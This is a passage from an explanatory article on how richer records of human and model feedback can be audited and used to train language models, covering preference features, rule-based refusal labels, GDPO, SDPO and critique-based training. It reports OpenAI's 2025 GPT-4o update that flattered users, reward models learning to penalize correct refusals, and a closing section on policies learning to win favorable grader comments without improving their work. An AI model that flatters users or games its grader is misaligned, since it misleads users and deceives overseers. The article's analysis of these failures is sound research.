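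Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the two answers differ, for example "uses emojis". To check the description, a smaller model applies it to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the smaller model's judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values.

Only the final step uses the labels. For each feature, the researchers fit the formula

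P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(-(α + β × feature + γ × length difference)))

where β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between answers of equal length. They also convert this into a change in win rate. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold type raise an answer's win rate by 19 points, and refusing the request lowers it by 31.

Together, the features predict people's choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data and 0.5 for guessing. Movva and colleagues calculate that the features achieve 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing (calculating it from the two averages gives 65%). That is a lot for about four readable features per pair, but an audit that relies on them will miss roughly a third of what a reward model can learn from the labels.

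Some Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a model judge matched 60.4% of the explanations to at least one of the pair's active features. It also matched 33.3% of them to at least one of four random inactive features, so the matching was fairly lenient. The stocking experiment also suggests that people's explanations don't reliably show why they made their choices.

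The features are correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure any of them caused a choice. In Community Alignment, for example, emphasizing sustainability is associated with a 34-point drop in an answer's win rate. After reading the examples, the researchers found it more likely that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. An auditor who saw only the number might conclude that the annotators dislike environmentalism, though 75% of them place themselves in the political center or on the left.

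A reward model can still learn the correlation and give lower scores to responses that discuss sustainability, even when a user asks about it. Such a feature is therefore a useful warning about what training on the labels might do, although it is poor evidence of why someone made a particular choice.

Movva and colleagues tested one such warning. In the LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature, one answer correctly refuses a toxic request and the other often complies, and people overwhelmingly picked the one that complied. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these labels and retrained a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). Its performance on other questions didn't measurably change.

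This is good evidence that those labels, as a group, had made the reward model less safe. It doesn't show how a policy trained with that reward model would behave. Reversing labels in bulk also reverses any that were right. The same labels affect LMArena's public rankings, where reversing them moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 Elo points.

The analysis also showed that some datasets conflict. HH-RLHF annotators prefer refusing a violent or illegal request to complying with it, while LMArena users vote against refusals. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains on partly contradictory labels and can't see the conflict by looking at individual labels.

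Community Alignment's annotator identifiers also made it possible to check whether individual annotators share the overall preference for lists. Answers written in paragraphs instead of bullet points have a win rate 48 points lower overall, but estimating the effect for each annotator showed that about 18% prefer paragraphs.

### Principles inferred from choices

An earlier method summarizes the pattern in a set of labels as written principles. In constitutional AI, a model judges outputs by a list of principles called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reversed this process by starting with the labels and searching for a short list of principles that would help a model reproduce them.

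The algorithm prompts a model with each labeled pair of outputs to propose principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs to pick an output, and the algorithm keeps the principles that most often lead to the same choices as the labels.

A criterion written by someone who has seen the choice may only restate it, so the researchers tested the principles on pairs that hadn't been used to extract them. In one test, they reversed all the labels in a dataset of ordinary human preferences to see whether the method could recover preferences that the model doesn't share. GPT-4o's choices on new pairs matched 66% of the reversed labels when it used principles it had extracted from 65 pairs, compared with 27% without them.

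An agreement rate of 66% is well short of reproducing the labels. Findeis and colleagues call a constitution a "lossy" compression of the data and say it is not unique, so two auditors could extract different principles from the same file and both find that theirs fit. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as the method of Findeis and colleagues. Their method also found the preference against refusals on LMArena, which the older one missed.

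Many explanations fit any one choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wanted small classes, but a preference for names early in the alphabet would explain the choice equally well. The paper's method is to narrow down the explanations and then ask the person who made the choice.

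A language model lists reasons for choosing each option in a pair, without knowing what anyone chose, and condenses them into a few dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. It then compares options on each dimension, and the researchers use these comparisons to find the matching direction in the options' embeddings. After each choice, the system shows the person up to three inferences, such as that they love emotional depth. In one version, the person can confirm or remove each inference. In another, they can change its strength, from "skip" to "love".

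The researchers tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. Predicting the choices from ten named dimensions was more accurate than predicting them from ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The table gives the further change when the predictions also used people's corrections:

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
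|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | -0.7 points |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

In all four cases, participants preferred the summary of their tastes that used their corrections, even in the film experiment with confirming and removing, where the corrections didn't improve the predictions. An auditor who asks people whether a description of their preferences is right should therefore also check whether it predicts new choices, because a "yes" isn't proof.

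Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the method to language models' answers, but didn't test it with people in that setting. Fifteen dimensions, such as conciseness and clarity, covered only about 6% of the variation between answers, whereas ten dimensions covered about 15% for films and for dilemmas. Inferring why someone preferred one chatbot's answer is probably harder than inferring why they picked a film.

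### Rewards with several ingredients

An auditor can see directly what went into a reward if the developer stored each part separately. An update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, shows what the parts can reveal. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

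OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written guidelines, and whether users like it. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Earlier the same week, OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

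OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights, but an invented case shows how such a shift could work. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the policy writes one honest answer and one flattering answer:

| | Main signal | User signal | Reward with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Reward with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

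If the log contained only the rewards 0.68 and 0.69, an auditor would see two almost equally good answers. With both signals recorded, the auditor can recalculate the rewards for any weights and find that the flattering answer scores higher once the user signal's weight exceeds about 0.29. The auditor can then search the whole log for pairs whose order depends on that signal.

Finding out what the signal did to the trained model is harder. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI suspects that combining them caused the harm. If so, testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem. Even three changes can be combined in eight ways, and each combination requires its own training run.

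The case also shows how easily a developer can set aside a comment with no number attached. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update based on users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to letting such concerns block a release.

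### Storing every step behind a label

Symbolic Preference Labeling, Lyu and Rahmani's system of stored decisions and fixed rules, judges whether a model was right to refuse a request.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model first picks one of ten topics for the prompt and answers five yes/no questions about it: whether the user presents the request as learning or research, as history, or as fiction, and whether the user asks for a specific method or for step-by-step instructions. It then answers four questions about each response: whether the response refuses, gives substantive information, includes warnings, or points to resources such as a crisis line. The system stores all these answers, which Lyu and Rahmani call attributes.

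Eight fixed rules turn the attributes into a verdict on each response. In the table, a prompt is "sensitive" if its topic is one of eight subjects, such as self-harm, violence, or chemistry and biology. It is "framed" if the user presents it as learning, history or fiction, and "practical" if the user asks for a method or steps.

| Prompt | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Benign topic | Refuses | Unjustified refusal |
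| Benign topic | Gives information | Helpful compliance |
| Sensitive, framed, not practical | Refuses | Unjustified refusal |
| Sensitive, framed, not practical | Gives information | Helpful compliance |
| Sensitive, practical | Refuses | Justified refusal |
| Sensitive, practical | Gives information | Harmful compliance |
| Self-harm, unless framed and not practical | Refuses but offers resources | Justified refusal |
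| Any | Neither refuses nor gives information | Partial compliance |

The two verdicts are then compared using a fixed ranking, from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal, and harmful compliance. If two responses get the same verdict, or if no rule applies to one of them, the pair gets no label.

Suppose a student asks, for a chemistry class, why some reactions explode. The topic is sensitive, but the student frames the question as learning and doesn't ask how to do anything. Explaining the chemistry is therefore helpful compliance, a refusal is unjustified, and the label favors the explanation. If the model had wrongly recorded that the student asked for a specific method, the explanation would count as harmful compliance and the label would favor the refusal. An auditor who disagreed with that label could trace it to that one attribute.

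Lyu and Rahmani used a logic-checking program to confirm that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same response. Of their 481 pairs of responses, eleven tied and five others had at least one response that matched no rule, which left 465 labels. They recomputed all 465 from the stored attributes, the rules and the ranking, without calling the language model again.

For comparison, the same Llama model also judged the responses directly. Both methods labeled 443 of the pairs, and they gave opposite labels on 93 of those. Neither method is ground truth, but an auditor can check how a label was reached only if its steps were stored.

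### When a reproducible label is wrong

A label recomputed from attributes repeats any error in them, so Lyu and Rahmani also checked the attributes that describe prompts. They had six people label 200 prompts and compared the model's answers with the most common human answer. The second column below covers prompts on which the model gave a usable answer and the raters didn't tie. The last column is Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

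| Attribute | Agreement with raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 100% | 1.00 |
| History | 96.9% | 0.71 |
| Asks for a specific method | 93.7% | 0.87 |
| Topic | 78.6% | 0.72 |
| Learning or research | 78.5% | 0.48 |
| Asks for step-by-step instructions | 76.4% | 0.46 |

The figure for topic is probably too low, because 30 of the model's 40 errors used categories that weren't on the raters' forms. The problem is clearer for the two weakest attributes. The model marked 43 prompts as requesting step-by-step instructions when the raters didn't, and it missed none that they marked. It also marked 36 prompts as having a learning or research purpose when the raters didn't. The raters disagreed with each other most on that purpose attribute, so its definition may be partly at fault.

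The model gave no usable attributes for eight of the 200 prompts, a success rate of 96%. All eight failures were among the 22 prompts that were both harmful and about self-harm, while the 19 harmless prompts about self-harm caused none. In each failure, the model declined to fill in the form and encouraged the user to seek help. That might be a good reply to a person in distress, but it leaves more than a third of the most sensitive prompts without a label. An auditor who saw only the finished labels could not tell that these prompts were missing, so the record should also include failed attempts.

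The attributes also depend on which model assigns them. When GLM-4.5-Air described the prompts instead of Llama, 46 of the 465 labels reversed and ten pairs lost their label. With a Mistral model, 40 reversed and 29 pairs lost their label. When these models described only the responses, no label reversed, but some pairs lost theirs. The models differ mostly in how they describe what the user is asking for. On 2,572 other prompts, the three models assigned the same values for all six prompt attributes only 26% of the time.

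Stored attributes let an auditor work out which errors are most likely to change a label. Lyu and Rahmani changed one attribute at a time and recomputed the labels. Changing "asks for step-by-step instructions" from yes to no reversed only 2 of 109 labels, because nearly all of those prompts also asked for a specific method, which triggers the same rules. Changing "asks for a specific method" from yes to no reversed 34 of 219. An auditor with little time should therefore check the method attribute first, even though the model makes far more mistakes about step-by-step instructions.

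A label can be wrong even when every attribute is right. Suppose a user asks how to dispose of old painkillers safely. The topic is drugs, which the system files under chemistry and biology, and the user wants a specific method. Under the rules, a response with sound advice counts as harmful compliance and a refusal counts as justified, so the label ranks the refusal higher. Recomputing the label will always repeat this error, but the record does help the auditor see that the rules caused it. The record also identifies the 90 labels in the dataset that rank a justified refusal above harmful compliance, which are the ones to read first.

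Lyu and Rahmani could also measure how some of their labels affected a trained model. In an earlier version of the system, the Llama model described the prompt again with each response. In 291 of the 481 pairs, it gave two different descriptions of the same prompt. The final version has the model describe each prompt once, without showing it any response. This change reversed 65 of the 465 labels.

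They trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on each set of labels, five times each. On 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the model refused 43.8% of the time with the old labels and 40.8% with the new ones. On toxic prompts, the difference was too small to detect. Those 65 labels therefore affected the model, probably for the better, although the experiment can't show which version of any one label was right. The program counted refusals only by looking for typical phrases near the start of each response, so it didn't measure whether the other responses were helpful or safe.

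Nobody has yet shown that people audit better with such records. Lyu and Rahmani didn't test this or have people check the attributes that describe responses. An auditor with a full derivation might catch more errors than one with only two responses and a label, or might trust the tidy derivation and catch fewer. The method also suits refusals better than most judgments, because a few yes/no questions can largely settle whether a refusal was reasonable. It would be much harder to write eight rules for judging an explanation of the seasons.

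### What EU law asks developers to document

The European Union's AI Act requires some documentation of training data, but in much less detail. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, *Annex XI* (2024) of the Act requires providers to document how they obtained and selected their data and what methods they used to detect biases. Companies that build on these models are entitled to less under *Annex XII*, which covers the type and origin of the data and how the provider curated it.

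The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can choose to sign, includes a form that asks for a general description of the training process, including what the provider designed the model to optimize for. The recommended length is 400 words. The sample answer covers feedback in one sentence: the model is "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" (passes through the data). A provider could write that sentence without having kept any criteria, reasons or evaluators' identities. Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market, and regulators can see this part only on request.

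The Act requires more information about systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the documentation for these systems to describe labeling procedures and data cleaning where relevant. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that a July 2026 amendment deferred the dates for high-risk systems, so these duties may not apply yet.

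## What each level of detail lets a model learn

A developer can use a fuller feedback record in training to calculate a better reward, give the policy information besides a reward, or turn old judgments into rewards for a new goal. Many experiments change the reward and add other information at the same time, so it takes care to work out which change produced an improvement.

### Separate scores

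Suppose the policy writes four explanations of the seasons and an evaluator scores each one for accuracy and completeness. Developers usually add each explanation's two scores and give GRPO the total.

| | Accurate | Complete | Total | GRPO advantage | Normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Answer 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
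| Answer 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1.73 | -1.58 |

GRPO makes answers 1, 2 and 3 more likely by the same amount, even though answer 1 is accurate but incomplete and the other two are complete but inaccurate. Storing the separate scores doesn't help if the algorithm adds them up before using them. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that GRPO gives the same update for every combination of scores with the same weighted total.

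The last column shows the alternative from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation for each criterion separately, then adds the results. Accuracy has an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so answer 1 gets +1.73 for accuracy. It gets -1 for completeness, for a total of +0.73. A final step, not shown in the table, rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of criteria.

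GDPO's advantages also reflect how many criteria an answer wins on. If the policy generates only two answers, GRPO gives the better one the same advantage whether it wins on one criterion or both. GDPO doubles the advantage if it wins on both.

GDPO needs a separate score for each criterion, but it still combines them into one number per answer. It divides each criterion's scores by their standard deviation within the group, which gives a criterion more weight when its scores vary less. Answer 1 scores higher because accuracy was rarer than completeness in this group, not because anyone decided that accuracy matters more.

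This different scalar usually worked better in the experiments. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools correctly and in a required format. Over five runs, GRPO reached an average accuracy of 30.2% and formatted 76.3% of outputs correctly, while GDPO reached 32.8% and 80.7%. A simpler change, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted outputs.

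They also trained models to solve math problems within 4,000 tokens. A small DeepSeek model started with 29.8% accuracy on AIME, and 91.5% of its answers were too long. GRPO cut the share of overlong answers to 10.8% but lowered accuracy to 23.1%. GDPO cut that share to 6.5%, with 29.4% accuracy. GDPO led on AIME because it lost less accuracy, and none of the three models they trained in this setting beat its own starting score.

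Staying under the length limit is much easier than solving the problem, so the policies learned it first, and halving the weight of the length reward made little difference. Changing the aggregation rule had a larger effect. When the researchers gave points for length only to correct answers, a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its starting score of 55.4%. However, the share of answers that were too long also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer can apply a rule like this only if the feedback records both correctness and length for each answer.

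Even with separate normalization, a high score on one criterion can still outweigh a failure on another. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains AI agents for caregiving, points out that GDPO would treat safety as one of five scores. An agent that scores 8 on its goal but commits a safety violation could get a higher advantage than a safe agent that scores 5. The paper also objects that GDPO combines the scores from all turns of a conversation, so the policy can't learn which turn went wrong.

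### Credit for a single step

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (October 2026) compared adding a score to the reward with attaching it to the step that earned it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Each of the 14,000 training questions came with a list of the smaller questions it depends on and the passages that answer them.

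One question asks for the dynasty of a Burmese king's father, so the agent has to identify the king, then his father, then the father's dynasty. In one attempt, its search found passages for the king and the dynasty but nothing that linked the king to his father. The attempt's *coverage* score is 2/3. Its score on a stricter version is 1/3, because a passage counts only if the agent has also found the passages for every earlier step. A third score, *answer match*, measures only whether the correct answer appears somewhere in the retrieved text.

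The ordinary reward measures how well the final answer matches the reference, from 0 to 1. Adding a bonus for retrieval can put a worse answer above a better one, and the researchers measured how often this would happen. They took 2,617 pairs of saved attempts at the same question whose answers had earned different rewards, and recalculated the rankings:

| Weight of the bonus | Reversed by strict coverage | Reversed by answer match |
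|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19% | 0.38% |
| 0.25 | 0.57% | 1.49% |
| 1 | 1.99% | 3.90% |

They chose a weight of 0.25, which also guarantees that a perfect answer outranks a completely wrong one. These reversal rates are low, but the saved attempts came from policies that hadn't trained on the combined reward. A policy trained on it could learn to collect the bonus, which might make reversals more common.

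A small weight also gives less protection than it seems to, because the bonus alone determines which answer scores higher when the answers are otherwise tied, as with the optional point in the seasons rubric. In that case, a weight of 0.05 has almost the same effect as a weight of 1.

In another version, the researchers left the reward alone and gave extra advantage only to the words of the search query that had found the evidence. Training on the final answer alone gave an average score of 51.25 across seven sets of test questions. The retrieval scores raised it as follows:

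| Retrieval score | Added to the reward | Credited to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Strict coverage | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

To test whether credit had to go to the right search, Huang and colleagues shuffled it among different attempts at the same question. The result fell to 52.22 with the coverage score and to 50.39 with answer match, which was lower than training without any retrieval score. A developer who wants to assign credit to individual actions therefore has to record which action earned each score.

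The trained policy found more of the evidence, raising average coverage from 27.5% to 32.0%, but it wasn't clearly better at using what it found. The gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers made some development decisions using the same test questions.

### Policies that read the comments

A developer can also put the evaluator's words in the policy's prompt. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* trains a *feedback-conditional policy*, which takes a question and a comment and learns to write the kind of answer that would earn that comment. For a question x, an answer o and a comment c, the ideal policy is

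P(o given x and c) ∝ P(o under the starting model) × P(the evaluator writes c about o)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the starting model explains the seasons clearly 20% of the time and confusingly 80% of the time. The evaluator would describe 90% of the clear answers and 10% of the confusing ones as "accurate and clear". With that comment in its prompt, the ideal policy writes a clear answer 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%, of the time.

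The algorithm takes stored records, each with a question x, an answer o and a comment c. It places the comment before the question and trains the policy to predict the answer by maximizing the average of log P(o | x, c). This doesn't require calculating the evaluator's probabilities. The policy also learns from bad answers, because they show what kind of answer earns a bad comment.

Training has two stages. In the offline stage, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight answers to each question, and GPT-5-nano commented on one correct and one incorrect answer. In the online stage, the algorithm puts a favorable comment in the prompt, the policy answers, and GPT-5-nano writes a new comment on the answer. The algorithm then trains the policy on the answer paired with the new comment. If the prompt contained "accurate and clear" but GPT-5-nano wrote "skips a step", the answer becomes an example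 of skipping a step.

| Training | Five math tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Comments, offline stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Imitating correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |
| Best method with scalar rewards | 38.4% | 47.5% |

The comments worked as well as scalar rewards, but their 0.3-point lead is too small to show that they worked better. The comparison is fairly well matched, since GPT-5-nano both wrote the comments and supplied GRPO's scores. The method still relied on some numbers, because the researchers used correctness to choose the offline examples and GPT-5-nano's scores to choose the favorable comments.

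The policy learned what the comments meant. On one math test, it got 68.5% right when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. When the comment mentioned unnecessary code, 74.3% of the policy's answers contained code, compared with 22.7% for praise. Comments written like a casual user's also worked, although math accuracy was 2.5 points lower than with comments written like a professional reviewer's.

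In theory, a scalar reward could produce the same behavior for any one comment, because the ideal policy above maximizes log P(the evaluator writes c about o) minus the usual drift penalty with β = 1. Training on comments is more practical because one run covers many of them, so a user can later ask for a different kind of answer without a new reward.

### A policy as its own teacher

Comments can also help find the faulty part of an answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). The policy first answers a question without feedback. The same model, now called the *self-teacher*, then receives the question together with the feedback and recalculates the probability of every token in the original answer. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the self-teacher's, so the policy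 learns to do without the feedback.

SDPO differs from GRPO mainly in the advantage. In the version of GRPO used for comparison, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the two are

GRPO advantage = the answer's reward - the group's average reward

SDPO advantage = log(token's probability with feedback / its probability without feedback)

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The policy writes "range(1, n + 1)", and the feedback is "Don't include n." The probabilities below are invented and assume that half the answers in the group passed and this answer failed.

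| Token | Without feedback | With feedback | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "range" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | -0.5 |
| "+" after "n" | 0.80 | 0.10 | -2.08 | -0.5 |
| ")" after "n", which the policy didn't write | 0.15 | 0.85 | +1.73 | none |

GRPO makes the whole of a wrong answer less likely, including the parts that were right. SDPO changes only the part that the feedback concerns, and it also raises the probability of a better token that the policy never generated. SDPO adds little computing time because the self-teacher doesn't generate any text.

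Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. Training used half of each problem's tests and the final score used all of them, so these figures measure progress on the problems used in training.

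On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a scalar reward, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. If one attempt at a question succeeded, the self-teacher received that attempt as an example when reassessing the failed ones.

In this second result, SDPO beat GRPO on average without any written comments from evaluators. A pass/fail reward identified a correct answer, and the model learned more from that answer with SDPO than with GRPO. Some of SDPO's advantage therefore comes from how it assigns credit, and a developer could get that part of the advantage without collecting comments. But the average depends heavily on one case. With the model Olmo3-7B, SDPO scored 80.0% on chemistry and GRPO scored 56.7%. Across the other nine combinations of model and subject, SDPO led by only about 1 point on average, and GRPO scored higher in three of them.

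A further test on the programming problems separates the effects of different kinds of feedback:

| What the self-teacher received | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error output only | 39.9% |
| A correct answer from the same group only | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 44.5% |

Error output alone did no better than GRPO's 41.2%, and a correct answer alone did only slightly better. Together they added about 7 points. The error output therefore helped mainly when paired with a correct answer, which suggests keeping the successful attempts at a question linked to the failed ones. More information can also hurt, as when including the original attempt made the self-teacher stick too closely to it.

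Part of the benefit remains even when the algorithm reduces the feedback to one number per answer. When the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, giving every token the same value, training still beat GRPO, though by less than full SDPO did.

Feedback in words has a clearer advantage on problems the policy almost never solves, as the theory of language feedback predicts. If every attempt fails, GRPO has nothing to learn from, but SDPO can still use the error messages. On nine very hard problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model and 35.6% for putting past feedback in the prompt without training.

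SDPO works badly with weak models because the self-teacher is limited by how well the model can use feedback. It beat GRPO only slightly on the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing in GRPO's advantages helped the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) but slightly hurt the larger ones. Misleading feedback is a risk at any model size because SDPO has no separate check on whether a comment is right.

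### Second attempts

Other methods use comments to get better answers and then reward those answers in the usual way. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called Critique-GRPO. If all the policy's answers to a question are wrong, the policy rewrites them using a critique. The algorithm adds some of the rewritten answers to the group, preferring correct ones, and trains on the whole group with pass/fail rewards.

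They varied the critique while keeping the rest of the method the same. The scores are averages over eight tests of math, science and general reasoning:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best GRPO version, no critiques | 42.66% | 64.46% |
| Critique gives only the verdict "incorrect" | 44.62% | 66.03% |
| Critique also gives the correct final answer | 45.30% | 66.29% |
| Critique analyzes the solution step by step | 47.08% | 68.26% |

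The verdict "incorrect" contains no more information than a reward of 0, yet it accounts for over 40% of the total gain on both models. That part of the gain must come from the second attempt and the way the algorithm trains on it. The rest seems to depend on the critique's content. On questions that a GRPO-trained model had failed in all four attempts, step-by-step critiques led to a correct rewrite 55% of the time, compared with 7% for the bare verdict.

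Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time. Language feedback with a randomly chosen rewrite added 0.6 points, choosing better rewrites added 0.7, and giving more weight to unlikely words in the rewrites added 3.1. The critiques also contributed to the later gains, because without them there would be fewer good rewrites to choose from or give more weight to. Still, these results show that a developer could store excellent critiques and gain very little if the training method uses them poorly.

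*STRIDE* also trains the critic, a second model that comments on each step of a solution and learns from whether its overall verdict is right. When the critic finds an error, the policy starts again from the faulty step and from each earlier one, in case the real mistake came sooner. Only a correct final answer earns a reward. If a bad comment makes every new attempt fail, all the rewards are equal and the policy doesn't change. This protects the policy from most bad comments, although an attempt that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning still earns the reward. These guided attempts take only one-thirteenth of the training schedule, and *STRIDE* reports that they help on problems the policy had never solved.

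### How far pass/fail rewards go

A developer might reasonably ask whether any of this is worth the trouble, given how well pass/fail rewards have worked. Their best results are on tasks where a program can check the outcome, such as math problems with a known answer and code with tests. The experiments above used the same kinds of tasks, so they allow a fairly direct comparison:

| Method and starting model | Before training | Scalar rewards | Richer feedback |
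|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO on code, Qwen3-8B | 27.9% | 41.2% | 48.8% |
| Critique-GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0% | 42.7% | 47.1% |
| Critique-GRPO, Qwen3-8B | 53.2% | 64.5% | 68.3% |
| Feedback-conditional policy on math, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0% | 38.4% | 38.7% |

In each row, scalar rewards alone produced 64% to 97% of the total improvement. On such tasks, a developer with a reliable test and a capable model should probably start with pass/fail rewards and add critiques if progress stops. Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, for example, stopped improving after about 120 training steps. Using eight times as many training questions didn't help, and the model still failed all four attempts at 29% of the questions.

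The objection is weaker for tasks like giving advice or explaining the seasons, where no program can check the answer. The reward for these tasks depends on somebody's judgment, and the judge often writes comments anyway. However, these experiments can't show how much the comments would add. Hübotter and colleagues name open-ended writing as an open question for SDPO.

### Using old judgments for a new goal

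Richer records can also save a developer from collecting judgments again. What this requires depends on what has changed:

| Change | What the developer needs | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| New weights or a new aggregation rule | The result on each criterion | A criterion that nobody judged |
| An evaluator turns out to be unreliable | Each evaluator's separate judgments, linked to an identifier | Outputs that only this evaluator judged |
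| A group of labels turns out to be wrong | The prompts and outputs, and a way to find the affected labels | Doubt about what the right labels are |

Under the rubric for the seasons, a short answer and a longer one both received a reward of 0.66. Suppose the developer decides that explaining why summer sunlight is more direct is essential, and raises its weight from 0.7 to 1.0. The short answer's reward falls to 1.9/3.2, or 0.59, and the longer one's rises to 2.2/3.2, or 0.69. The tied pair now yields a preference label, without anyone rereading the answers.

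Dropping an evaluator is just as easy in the original table of three evaluators. Without evaluator 3, one of the remaining two accepts the answer, so the reward rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

Relabeling requires less detail. Reversing a group of LMArena labels, as described earlier, needed only the prompts, answers and labels. The new labels are new judgments, so the developer should store them next to the old ones.

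A developer can use recalculated judgments directly in DPO. To use them in GRPO, the developer first has to train a reward model on them or give them to a model judge as examples.

### Why stored feedback goes stale

An accurate judgment of an old answer can become less useful because the policy no longer writes answers like it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, where they trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. Testing a proposal requires training a model, and they estimate that testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical GRPO run would cost over $16 million. They therefore had GPT-6 Sol predict each proposal's benefit from the records of 100 real experiments, and used its predictions as rewards.

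The researchers then tested some of the policy's proposals to see how often GPT-6 Sol ranked pairs correctly. It was right 72% of the time at step 16, early in training, but only 37% of the time at step 128, which is worse than guessing. GPT-6 Sol and the 100 records didn't change, but training had moved the policy towards proposals that the records didn't cover and that GPT-6 Sol overrated.

In one case, GPT-6 Sol predicted that a change to the training algorithm would help, but it did harm. The policy proposed the change more and more often, until it made up 79% of proposals for one family of models. In a parallel run, the researchers tested the change early and added the result to the records, and its share fell to 8%.

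That run periodically tested the policy's highest-rated new proposals and added the results, which kept GPT-6 Sol's ranking accuracy at 61%. The choice of proposals mattered as much as their number. Testing random proposals instead reduced the average benefit of the final policy's proposals by more than a third. Developers who collect human judgments could similarly ask people to check the outputs that the reward model currently scores highest.

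Lin and colleagues gave a model the records in its prompt, whereas most developers train a reward model on them, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the same thing can happen to any scorer whose evidence comes from an earlier policy. Comments can also become outdated. A remark about one phrase in an old answer does little to correct a policy that has stopped writing that phrase, though it may still help a reward model learn what evaluators object to.

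### Learning about the grader

Training on comments could also teach a policy to get favorable comments without improving its work. A feedback-conditional policy has to learn something about the evaluator, because its target includes the probability that the evaluator would write a given comment. If the evaluator tends to praise confident mistakes, a policy prompted with praise will make more of them.

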